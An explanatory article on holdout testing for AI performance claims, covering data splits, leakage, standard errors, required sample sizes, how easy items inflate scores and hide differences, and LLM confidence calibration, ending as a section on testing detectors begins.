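# Holdout Tests for AI Performance Claims: Unseen Test Sets, Easy Examples and Transfer Tests

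## What a performance claim says and what a holdout set checks

A holdout set is a collection of test questions, tasks or scenarios that the developers of an AI system keep from the system and from themselves until they have decided what to claim about it. The developers or an outside examiner then run the system on those items and compare its score with the claim. Researchers have worked this way, more or less strictly, since the early programs for reading handwriting around 1960.

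A typical claim is "Our system scores 94%." Suppose the system correctly answered 940 of 1,000 questions about tax law. The claim is true of those 1,000 questions, but knowing this is nearly useless in itself, because the developers must already have had the answers to mark the test. A firm that buys the system cares about the questions its clients will bring next month, so the 94% is useful mainly as a prediction about questions nobody has tried yet. The 940 correct answers are evidence for that prediction, and the strength of the evidence depends on how the developers obtained it.

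*New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarises Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, and names the two readings. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the particular questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Evaluators often publish one number without saying which they mean. The choice matters because two systems can differ clearly on the test questions even when there is too little evidence to show that they differ across the wider universe.

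Few of these claims now go through peer review before they reach the public, so readers have to check them themselves. According to Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, the main way of establishing what a model can do has largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blog posts, where companies highlight their results on a selection of benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard set of items with a scoring rule that developers use to compare their systems.

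### Training, validation, public and holdout sets

The *training set* is the material the system learns from. Developers use a *validation set* to choose between versions, scoring several settings on it and keeping the best. A *public set* contains items that developers can see or can score against repeatedly, and most famous benchmarks are public sets. Developers do not see the *holdout set* or score against it until the claim is fixed.

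Which of these a set is depends on how it is used, not on its label. A worked example in *Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge course text, splits 1,000 items into 900 for training and 100 for testing. An existing method scores 68% on the test items, and a student's own method scores 64%. The student changes a setting and gets 62%, then keeps going and reports 77% after eight experiments. The 100 items began as a holdout set but had become a validation set by the second attempt, because the student was using them to choose between versions.

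Keeping a test set secret is not enough to make it a holdout set. For the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that ran from 2006 to 2009, Netflix kept about three million ratings secret. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, explains that the company used half of them for a running leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner. No contestant ever saw a rating from either half, but 5,169 teams made 44,014 submissions and could adjust their methods to each leaderboard score. The leaderboard half was therefore effectively public, and only the other half could serve as a holdout set.

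Many authors call all of these "test sets", and some swap "test" and "validation". Asking who scored what against the items, and when, is safer than relying on the names.

### Benchmark scores, simulation results and best-of-many claims

A *benchmark score* is the share of a fixed set of items that a system passes. It is meant to indicate how well the system would do on untried items of the same sort, such as next month's tax questions.

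A *simulation result* is a score from an artificial environment, such as a driving simulator or a mock company network. The untried items may be further runs in the same simulator, and if the developers make claims only about those runs, the result works like any benchmark score. Developers usually want to claim more. For example, a company that reports 94% of simulated deliveries completed would like its customers to treat that figure as evidence about deliveries on real streets.

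A *best-of-many claim* is based on the highest of several scores, whether they come from rival systems, versions, runs or settings. Examples are "the best of the twelve systems we tested, at 94%" and the student's 77%. Such a claim predicts that the winner would do as well, and perhaps win again, on items that weren't used to choose it.

A single sentence in a press release can make all three claims. Suppose engineers test forty controllers for a delivery robot on a fixed set of simulated scenarios and announce only the best score. That score depends on the scenarios they used, on the simulator, and on their choosing the highest of forty results.

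### Two conditions for an unbiased estimate

Let $p$ be the share of the whole population of items that the system would pass. That is the number the buyer wants, and nobody can observe it directly. Draw one item at random from the population and the chance that the system passes it is $p$. Draw $n$ items, write $x_i = 1$ for a pass on item $i$ and $x_i = 0$ for a failure, and take the average as the score, $\hat{p}$. Then

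$$E[\hat{p}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E[x_i] = p.$$

The score's average over all the holdout sets the examiner might have drawn is $p$, so the score is an unbiased estimate of $p$. The score on any one set may still be too high or too low. The argument doesn't depend on how the system works inside, so the same check works for a ten-line formula and a large language model.

It does rest on two conditions.

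1. The system was fixed beforehand, in the sense that nothing about it, including the developers' choice of this version over another, depends on the holdout items.
2. The items are a random draw from the population that the claim is about.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give nearly the same list for error rates instead of pass rates. They add that the items must be independent and numerous enough. Too few items make the score imprecise without biasing it up or down, so the requirement for enough items concerns chance error, which is discussed below.

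Leaked items break the first condition. If the training data contains test items or close copies of them (contamination), or if the system can look up answers during the test, its chance of passing these particular items is no longer $p$ and is usually higher. Even a system frozen months before the test can depend on the items, if they were on the internet when developers gathered the training data.

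Choosing between versions by their test scores also breaks the first condition, though less visibly, because it can happen even when no version was trained on any test item. Each version's score depends partly on ability and partly on luck with these particular items. The version with the highest score tends to have been lucky, so its published score tends to overstate its ability.

When circumstances change, the second condition fails because the test items no longer come from the population in the claim. The score may still be a good estimate for the population they did come from. An old collection of handwritten digits from NIST is an example. According to *Datasets*, the training digits came from about two thousand Census Bureau employees and the test digits from five hundred high-school students. If an engineer had held back some of the employees' digits and scored a program on those,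 the score would have been a sound estimate for people like the employees but only a guess for the students. The researchers who later built MNIST, for years the standard digit benchmark, mixed the two sources so that training and test items came from one population. That made the comparison of methods cleaner, but the test no longer measured how well a program trained on one group's digits could read the other's.

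### The chance error in one score

A fair draw still leaves luck in the score. For items marked right or wrong, each $x_i$ has variance $p(1-p)$, the average of $n$ independent items has variance $p(1-p)/n$, and the typical size of the chance error, the *standard error*, is the square root of that:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a score of 50% on 1,000 items, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 1000} \approx 0.016$, or 1.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, from roughly 47% to 53%. If an examiner repeatedly drew fresh sets of 1,000 items and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true $p$.

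Evaluators don't know $p$, so they use the observed score in its place. NIST describes the same calculation as the standard deviation of the results divided by $\sqrt{n}$, and finds that it gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy. The intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the test, because the formula partly measures variation from how those questions were sampled.

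The formula accounts only for chance error. If half of the 1,000 items had leaked into the training data, a score of 50% would still have a margin of error of 3 points either way, and the calculation would not reveal the leak.

### How the method arose

In the late 1950s, several American laboratories were building programs to read handwriting, and each tested its program on its own samples. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards, and tested other groups' methods on them. Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method, but it scored only 19.6% on the shared characters. The original figure was therefore a poor guide to how well the method would read other people's handwriting. We can't tell from this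 comparison how much of the 78.4% came from familiarity with the original samples, because both the handwriting and the testers had changed.

Highleyman offered to mail the data to anyone who would pay for copying and shipping. Bledsoe used it to train his program on the characters of 40 writers and test it on those of the other 10. Orr and Kang think this is probably the first documented split between training and test data.

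Textbooks soon began to teach the rule for using such a split. *Datasets* quotes a 1973 textbook on pattern classification that warns against testing on the training data and against a less obvious mistake, "training on the testing data", which happens when a designer refines a program through a long series of tests on the same items. In a textbook still current in 2017, the statisticians Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman advise readers to keep the test set in a "vault" and bring it out only at the end of the analysis.

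The method became widespread through research funding. In the mid-1980s the US defence research agency DARPA had grown wary of AI projects that promised more than they delivered, and its programme manager Charles Wayne proposed to fund speech recognition on the basis of scores on shared data. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how this arrangement, later known as the Common Task Framework, worked: everyone could have the data for building a system, and the examiners measured performance on unseen data. In DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, the most advanced AI did no better than statistical methods that specialists thought of as dumb, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The programme also led researchers to test their systems very often, which the textbooks warned against. The linguist Kenneth Church recalled that researchers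 who had objected to two official tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

### Hardt's account: broken rules and real progress

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, studies that habit. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) reduces the method to two steps: split the data, then allow anything on the training part and rank the models on the test part. In an essay that his institute published before the book, he points out that the test part was never used as the theory required, because practitioners put test sets on the internet when statisticians wanted them locked away. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of things such as frogs and trucks, and each paper may represent many unreported trials. According to the textbook, this much reuse should have made the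 scores worthless. Yet researchers guided by another image benchmark, ImageNet, made real improvements for nearly a decade after a neural network won its 2012 contest. Hardt therefore calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", a phrase Quanta Magazine repeated in its October 2026 interview with him.

The best evidence for this view comes from Recht and colleagues, who in 2019 built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran a large collection of older and newer models on them. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 points, according to Koyejo's *Compass and certificate*. The order of the models hardly changed, though the newer ones should have lost their lead if years of repeated testing had merely fitted them to the old items. *Datasets* attributes the fall to a slight difference between the new pictures and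 the old. So in this case the harm came from breaking the second condition. Everyone had been breaking the first by reusing the test sets, but that did much less harm than textbook warnings suggested.

Researchers do not fully understand why reusing test sets has done so little harm. One explanation in *Datasets* is that researchers publish only when they beat the record by a clear margin, so small lucky gains go unpublished and later work does not build on them. Blum and Hardt turned this custom into a leaderboard rule that releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. They proved that the best score on such a leaderboard stays accurate.

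This argument defends rankings. Hardt says that accuracy figures, unlike the order of models, do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one. Koyejo compares a benchmark to a compass rather than a certificate, because it can point developers towards better systems without certifying that any of them has reached a given level. The successful history of benchmarks therefore lends very little support to a claim about a level, such as "Our system scores 94%".

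Even the rankings are less reliable than they were. Language models train on huge collections of web text, so an evaluator seldom knows which test material was in a model's training data. Hardt argues that a worse model may rank higher because its training prepared it better for the test. He proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme of voluntary tests on blind data in a sequestered environment. The programme starts with quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The agency warned against assuming that early scores from so few datasets predict performance across all real-world applications.

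## Designing the holdout set: what to separate and how many items

An examiner building a holdout set has to decide what to keep apart from the training data. Holding back items at random is the easiest choice and often the wrong one, because the score then supports only a claim about more items from the same sources. If a hospital wants to use a scan reader on new patients, the holdout set must contain patients the system has never seen. The usual choices are these:

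| What the examiner holds back | Claim the score supports | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random items | The system will do this well on more items from the same sources | Whether it merely recognises those patients, authors or code repositories |
| Whole groups, such as all scans of a patient or all tasks from a code repository | It will do this well on new patients or repositories | Anything the groups have in common, such as one hospital's scanner |
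| Items from later dates | It will do this well on material that appears after training | Whether the later items nearly repeat earlier ones |
| Whole task types | It can do kinds of task it has not practised | Much of the variety among tasks, since few types are usually available |
| Items unlike anything in training | It can handle unfamiliar material | How well it does on the familiar material that may fill most of its working day |

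The robot benchmark LIBERO, for instance, can't support a claim about new task types because it reuses its training tasks for testing. Any of the five can fail with language models, since the test items may already be in the web text the models were trained on.

The choice of split can change a score a lot. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction*, Klamt, Nejdl and Tang (2026) tested a standard method for predicting which PROTACs (molecules that make a cell destroy a chosen protein) will work. They measured AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The method scored 0.902 with a random split, 0.668 when they held back every molecule aimed at a given protein, and 0.616 when they held back whole protein families. Splitting by scaffold, the core skeleton of a molecule,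 still gave 0.897, because 99.6% of the test molecules shared a target protein with some training molecule.

Part of the fall from 0.902 to 0.668 comes from a change in the scoring method. The 0.902 figure pools all the molecules, while 0.668 is an average of separate scores for each protein. Scored protein by protein, the random split gives 0.755, so the like-for-like fall is about 0.09. Klamt and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to differences between laboratories' measurements, which a better model could not remove. An examiner comparing two splits should therefore score both the same way, and shouldn't assume that memorisation explains the whole difference.

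### A worked example: one patient on both sides

Suppose researchers have brain scans of 200 people, half of them with Alzheimer's disease, and cut each scan into ten flat slices. They shuffle the 2,000 slices and put 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set. The brain in a test slice is absent from the training set only if its other nine slices also landed in the test set. The chance of that is about $0.2^9$, or one in two million. Almost every test slice therefore shows a brain that the system was trained on, along with its diagnosis.

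*Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues, 2021) compared both kinds of split on real scans of 200 people, using three neural networks. When the scans were split by slice, the networks classified between 94% and 99% of the test slices correctly. When all of a person's slices were kept on one side of the split, the same networks classified between 66% and 69% correctly. Another team had earlier reported 96% accuracy on this dataset, and the team's code showed that they had split by slice.

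They then gave each person a diagnosis at random, so there was nothing about the disease to learn. Splitting by person gave about 50% accuracy, as expected by chance. Splitting by slice still gave about 95%, so the networks must have been recognising individual brains and recalling the label attached to each. Researchers who suspect a split can shuffle the labels between patients, retrain, and see whether the accuracy stays above chance.

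If the same person's recordings appear in both the training and test sets, a program can get the diagnosis right just by recognising the person. In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, researchers trained a program only to tell people apart by their brain waves, then looked up the diagnosis of whichever person it named. This separated people with depression from the rest perfectly. When the data were split by person, a conventional classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.94, so the recordings probably did contain a real sign of depression, but the bad split had inflated the result.

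Separating related items sometimes has little effect on the headline score. In *MalariaNet*, Hou, He and colleagues (2026) used 27,558 images of blood cells from only about 200 patient slides. Splitting by slide instead of by cell lowered their detector's accuracy from 97.1% to 95.6%. That drop is within the variation between training runs, although accuracy fell for all eight designs they tested. The change in split had a much larger effect on their conclusions about design. One modification had seemed to add 7 points of accuracy at other sites, but when they split by slide it added 1.8 points, with a run-to-run variation of 5.5.

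Readers often can't tell how a paper split its data. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of programs that read dental X-rays, found that only four of sixteen publications confirmed splitting by patient. It recommends that journal editors treat an unstated split as a red flag.

### Leakage through a bad split

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Their latest count, from May 2024, is 648 papers in 30 fields (Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*). One review of legal research found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers. The totals cover only fields where someone looked for leakage, so they don't measure how common it is in science as a whole. Kapoor and Narayanan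 guess in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* (AI Snake Oil) that the true number of affected papers is vastly higher.

They sort the errors into eight types, four of which concern poor separation of training and test data:

- The researchers have no test set and score the system on its training data.
- They process all the data together before splitting it. For example, they create extra copies of rare cases to balance the data, and some copies end up on each side.
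- They use all the data to choose which measurements the system will see, so the chosen measurements already suit the test cases.
- The original data contains duplicates, which a random split scatters across both sides.

In a fifth type, an input gives away the answer. One study predicted high blood pressure from patient data that included whether each patient took drugs for it, and splitting the data differently would not have fixed that.

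The other three types involve a test set that doesn't match the claim. Researchers may train on data from after the test period, put the same people in the training and test sets, or test on an unrepresentative sample. Using the same people in both sets is an error only if the claim is about new people, so a clinic that wants to monitor its existing patients can reasonably test on new scans of them. One autism study had an unrepresentative sample because it left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Kapoor and Narayanan call this leakage too, but it is more exactly a failure to draw the test items from the population in the claim, since no information about those items reached the system.

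Fixing leakage can overturn a finding. Several papers in leading political science journals reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the advantage disappeared. They had to examine the code and data to find the errors, because none could be found by reading the papers alone.

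### Splits graded by similarity to the training data

Scans are easy to group by patient, but proteins, computer programs and exam questions are harder to group because they resemble each other by degrees. An examiner can instead measure how similar each test item is to the most similar training item, then report a separate score for each level of similarity.

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* for AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs, which predict how a small molecule such as a drug sits in a protein. They collected 2,600 structures that laboratories released after the programs' training cutoff of 30 September 2021. They matched each structure to the closest one in the training data and scored the similarity from 0 to 100, based on how much the binding pockets and the positions of the molecules overlapped.

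All four programs did worse as similarity fell. Walters, in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, describes the decline as almost linear and notes that below a similarity of about 80, the programs fall short of the 80–90% success that most papers report. In the least similar group (0 to 20), AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 23.3% of structures. Clinical Laboratory International reports that Isomorphic Labs' newer IsoDDE reached 50% in that group.

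Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether the unfamiliar structures were harder by running a conventional physics-based program, which they gave the correct protein shape and the location of the pocket. It did about equally well at every level of similarity, so difficulty of that kind can't explain the decline.

The study also shows why later dates are a weak guarantee of novelty. Every test structure came out after the cutoff, yet 75% of the molecules tested had a similarity above 50. For PoseBusters, a widely used test set, the figure was 87%. Walters notes that laboratories often release structures that are nearly identical to older ones, and a split by date counts these as new.

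A quick way to check whether a test set rewards memory is to test a program that only looks up similar training cases. Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, found close matches in the training data for 49% of the items in a standard test of how tightly drugs bind. They wrote a program that finds the five most similar training cases and averages their answers. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the true values, which was competitive with some published neural networks. After they removed the close matches from the training data, the correlation fell to 0.653.

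Examiners who need a single split can set a ceiling on the similarity between any training item and any test item. Alternatively, they can use software such as DataSAIL to minimize the total similarity across the split, as an *Addendum* to the original DataSAIL paper describes. A ceiling can miss similarities that its measure doesn't capture. The common limit of 40% shared protein sequence, for example, allows many proteins with the same shape, pocket and way of binding on both sides of the split. If users will meet both familiar and unfamiliar cases, the examiner can build a test set with the same mix, as *Machine learning for RNA-targeting drug design* (2025) suggests.

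### Where to get fresh items

*Writing items from scratch* gives good assurance that no answer is already online. Many coding benchmarks take their tasks from changes that open-source projects have accepted, so the solutions are public. For DeepSWE, the data company Datacurve commissioned 113 new tasks across 91 projects, often from those projects' maintainers. Epoch AI notes that the task writers never submitted their solutions to the projects, and that the tests check what the finished program does without requiring a particular implementation. Shi (2026), *DeepSWE*, a talk by a Datacurve engineer, reports a median of one task per project, which limits how much familiarity with a few projects can help.

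New tasks cover only the kinds of work their authors chose to include. Shi says that DeepSWE has too few tasks on locating bugs and reorganising existing code, though engineers spend much of their time on both. *MemTrace* (2026) counts 34 tasks in Python, 35 in TypeScript and 34 in Go, but only five each in JavaScript and Rust, too few to support a claim about either language. Datacurve has also published the tasks with reference solutions, so developers of later models may train on them.

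*Taking items from after the training cutoff* is less work, since new court rulings, exam papers and protein structures keep appearing. But some will be near-repeats, as already described, and the supply shrinks as newer models train on later data. Boltz-2, a later program of the same kind as AlphaFold 3, trained on data up to June 2023, which left only 1,028 of the 2,600 structures to test it on. The difficulty may also change over time. If a model does worse on this year's exam than on last year's, it may have seen last year's answers, or this year's exam may be harder.

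*Reserving part of a new benchmark at random* keeps the holdout items about as difficult as the published ones. Suppose one team writes and checks 1,200 items under the same instructions, draws 200 at random to hold back, and publishes the other 1,000. The two sets can then differ in difficulty only by chance, and the team can calculate how large that difference is likely to be. A second set written later may differ for other reasons too, as the lower scores on the rebuilt ImageNet suggest.

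Designers must draw the reserve items from the benchmark before releasing it, because afterwards any item may have entered a model's training data. The reserve will also have the benchmark's faults, such as wrong answers in the answer key or a poor mix of topics.

Drawing items individually can put closely related ones on both sides of the split. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by dividing its coding benchmark by whole repositories: 11 public, 12 held out and 18 private ones belonging to companies. But with so few repositories in each part, one part could easily be harder than another. If a benchmark has many small groups of related items, the examiner can draw whole groups at random and still get parts of similar difficulty.

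### How many items the set needs

Set the margin of error $m$ of a 95% interval equal to 1.96 standard errors and solve for the number of items:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

At a score of 50%, where the formula gives the widest interval, a margin of 3 points needs about 1,070 items, a margin of 1 point needs about 9,600, and a margin of 10 points needs fewer than 100. DeepSWE's 113 tasks, each run once, would give a margin of about 9 points. If the examiner makes a separate claim about a category, that category needs the full number of items. In Polaris' copy of the protein benchmark *Runs N' Poses*, the least similar group has only 76 items, so a score of 23% in that group has a margin of almost 10 points.

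The formula is unreliable for small sets, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it below a few hundred items. One test set for language models' tool use has 20 questions. If a model answers all 20 correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model were certain to be perfect. An exact calculation gives an interval from 83% to 100%.

### The standard error of the score gap

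Evaluators often compare a public score with a holdout score to see whether the public one is inflated. Both contain chance error. As Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains, the standard error of a difference between independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If the true pass rate is $p$ on both sets,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{public}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{holdout}}}\right)}.$$

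With 1,000 public items, 200 holdout items and a pass rate of 70%, the standard error of the gap between the two scores is $\sqrt{0.21 \times 0.006} \approx 0.035$, or 3.5 points. A gap under about 7 points, or two standard errors, is therefore weak evidence of inflation. A gap of zero is also weak evidence that the public score is sound, since a test of this size could easily miss real inflation of 5 or 6 points.

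Almost all of this error comes from the smaller set. No matter how many public items were added, the standard error would not fall below 3.2 points. Dividing the same 1,200 items into two sets of 600 would reduce it to 2.6. An examiner who mainly wants to detect inflation should therefore reserve about half the benchmark, even though this leaves developers fewer public items.

Comparing two systems on the same holdout set is easier, because both face the same hard and easy items. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the difference between the two systems' scores on each item. For two systems that each score about 70% on 200 items, treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 4.6 points. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the item-by-item method gives 3.2 points. Even so, a 2-point lead on a few thousand items is often no larger than the noise, according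 to *evalci* (2026).

### Why related items count for less

The formulas so far assume that each item adds independent evidence. Ten questions about one passage don't, because a system that misunderstands the passage will probably fail several of them. If every group has $k$ items and the results of two items in the same group have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ items are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

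independent ones. Take 200 coding tasks, ten from each of 20 projects, with a correlation of 0.3. They are worth about 54 independent tasks, and the standard error at 70% rises from 3.2 points to 6.2. With perfect correlation they would be worth 20, one for each project.

Miller measured the effect on real tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its true standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. Since precision grows with the square root of the number of items, those questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for a set of 250 school maths problems translated into several languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. Because the ratio varies this much, the examiner has to measure the effect for each test.

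Running the same items again makes a score more precise, but only up to a point. Epoch AI's DeepSWE scores average four runs of each of 113 tasks, which gives less precision than running 452 different tasks once. In an example of Miller's with difficulty spread evenly from impossible to trivial, four runs per task halve the variance. With the same spread, the 113 tasks would give a score as precise as about 226 tasks run once. Unlimited runs would raise that to 339 at most, because they average out the luck in the system's answers but not the luck in which tasks are in the test.

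## How easy examples raise the score and shrink the error bar

Easy items, like related ones, add less evidence than you would expect from their number. An easy item here is one that nearly every system can solve by doing the task, rather than through a shortcut. Passing it raises a system's score but gives little information about the system.

Suppose an examiner tests two systems on 1,000 tax questions. Before the test, a panel of accountants marks 100 of them as hard. Both systems answer the other 900 correctly. On the hard questions, system A gets 60 right and system B gets 50, so the examiner publishes scores of 96% and 95%.

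| | All 1,000 questions | The 100 hard questions | Work in which half the questions are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 96% ± 1.2 | 60% ± 9.6 | 80% ± 4.8 |
| System B | 95% ± 1.4 | 50% ± 9.8 | 75% ± 4.9 |
| A's lead | 1 point | 10 points | 5 points |

The margins are 95% intervals from the usual standard error formula. The last column is for a firm whose staff answer the simple questions themselves and pass on a mix of questions, half of them hard.

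A's headline score is an average of its scores on the two kinds of question, weighted by how many of each the test contains. If $h$ is the share of hard questions,

$$p = (1-h)\,p_{\text{easy}} + h\,p_{\text{hard}}.$$

With $h = 0.1$ this gives 96%, and with $h = 0.5$ it gives 80%. A's ability is the same in both cases.

The margin shrinks from 9.6 points to 1.2 for two reasons. Having ten times as many questions divides it by about 3.2, and having a score closer to 100%, where $p(1-p)$ is small, divides it by another 2.5. The result, 96% ± 1.2, is a sound estimate for a population in which nine questions out of ten are easy. But if half of a firm's questions are hard, its buyer would be wrong to read that estimate as ruling out a score below 94%.

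The lead shrinks because both systems pass the same 900 easy questions. Comparing failures instead of passes avoids this. A fails 40 questions and B fails 50, so A fails 20% less often, with or without the easy questions.

### Comparing systems on the items where they disagree

Counting failures makes A's lead visible, but the lead could still be luck. To find out, the examiner needs to know which questions each system got right. Suppose both systems solve 35 of the 100 hard questions, A alone solves 25, B alone solves 15, and neither solves the remaining 25.

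The questions that both systems pass or both fail can't favour either one. All the evidence about which is better comes from the 40 questions on which they disagree. Write $n_A$ for the number that only A solved and $n_B$ for the number that only B solved. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired results of this kind, uses

$$z = \frac{n_A - n_B}{\sqrt{n_A + n_B}} = \frac{25-15}{\sqrt{40}} \approx 1.6.$$

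The total number of questions doesn't appear in the formula, so adding another 9,000 easy questions would leave $z$ at 1.6. If the systems were equally good, the 40 disagreements would be like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would occur about 15% of the time. So A's lead is weak evidence that A is better. A would have needed a split of at least 27 to 13 to pass the usual 5% threshold.

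The same published scores can also be strong evidence that A is better. If A had solved every question that B solved, plus ten more, all ten disagreements would favour A. Equally good systems would produce a split that one-sided about twice in a thousand tests. Readers can't distinguish these two cases if they see only "96% against 95%", so an examiner who compares systems should publish the number of disagreements and how many favoured each system.

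If the examiner ignores the pairing and treats the two scores as independent, adding easy questions makes A's lead look less conclusive. The lead is 1.4 standard errors on the hard questions alone, but 1.1 on all 1,000 questions.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that typical comparisons in language processing have too little statistical power to detect the differences researchers report. Easy items make this problem harder to notice, because a test with 1,000 items looks large even if only 40 of them separate the systems.

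### How much an item reveals about ability

Item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for exams, puts a number on how informative an item is. In a common version, a system with ability $\theta$ passes an item of difficulty $d$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-d)}}.$$

The item's discrimination, $a$, measures how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. The information that the item gives about ability is

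$$I = a^2P(1-P).$$

With $a = 1$, an item that the system passes half the time gives 0.25 units of information about its ability, and an item that it passes 99% of the time gives 0.0099. About 25 of the easier items therefore give as much information as one of the harder items.

$P(1-P)$ measures information here, even though it measures chance error in the standard error formula, because it also determines how much the score changes with ability. A small improvement in ability raises $P$ by an amount proportional to $P(1-P)$, while the chance error is proportional only to the square root of $P(1-P)$. As items get easier and $P$ approaches 100%, both shrink, but the change in score shrinks faster than the chance error. The estimate of ability therefore becomes less precise even as the score becomes more precise.

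In the tax test, suppose that A has a 99.9% chance of passing each easy question and a 60% chance of passing each hard one. With $a = 1$ for every question, the 900 easy questions provide about 0.9 units of information in total and the 100 hard ones provide 24. The easy questions therefore make up 90% of the test but provide less than 4% of its information about A's ability.

An item that a system passes 1% of the time is as uninformative as one it passes 99% of the time, so harder items are not always better. The formula also depends on $a$, which is close to zero for an item with a wrong answer in the key, because a more able system is no more likely to give the "correct" response. Good systems tend to fail such items. If 20 of the 25 questions that neither system solved turned out to have wrong keys, A's true score on the hard questions would be 60 out of 80, or 75%. Evaluators should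 check the items that every system fails before treating them as the hardest part of the test.

### Stated confidence

Many systems attach a probability to each answer. A system is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Users rely on calibration to decide which answers to check.

Easy items can make poor calibration look good. Suppose model A states 95% confidence in each of its 1,000 answers and 96% of them are right, so its confidence looks almost perfect. It gets all the easy questions right but only 60% of the hard ones. In work where half the questions are hard, it would be right 80% of the time and overstate its accuracy by 15 points.

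Models adjust their confidence to the difficulty of a question, but often too little. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested this with a task whose difficulty they could control. They told a model a person's sex and minimum age, asked it to guess the age at which the person died, and asked how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. US life tables supplied the true probability. For the 1-year range, the eleven models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their average confidence was 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. The same models would therefore have appeared seriously overconfident in a test with only 1-year questions and underconfident in a test with only 20-year questions.

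Psychologists have known about the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise that makes confidence follow accuracy only loosely, so confidence falls too little when questions get harder and rises too little when they get easier.

The effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For each 10-point increase in difficulty, overconfidence grew by about 1.7 points in these models and 7.3 points in the other six. Over all the life-expectancy questions, the reasoning models' average confidence (53.5%) nearly matched their accuracy (54.2%), but they were still somewhat overconfident on the hardest questions. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

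Easy tasks can also hide the benefit of using a better signal than stated confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models do a task and then rate their confidence, their ability and the effort the task took, among other things. Stated confidence was persistently too high, and the effort ratings were less over-optimistic. For the proprietary models, adding one of these other ratings to confidence improved predictions of failure only a little on standard tasks from an older public collection, but substantially on hard tasks from benchmarks meant to stretch the best models. The two sets of tasks differ in more than difficulty, so this comparison is less clean than the one with life expectancy.

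Pooling different subjects causes the same problem. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), an older Llama model was nearly always right about languages and rivers but much less accurate about regions and awards. A pooled average would mostly reflect the easy subjects. The paper proposes giving every subject equal weight, which at least stops the easy ones from dominating. But equal weights assume that users ask about each subject equally often, and a company that mostly gets questions about awards would need different weights.

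### Detectors tested on obvious cases

Some AI systems are used to detect things, such as tumours in scans or lies told by other AIs. A test of such a detector can be easy because the cases it should flag are blatant, or because the cases it should clear look nothing like the ones it should flag.

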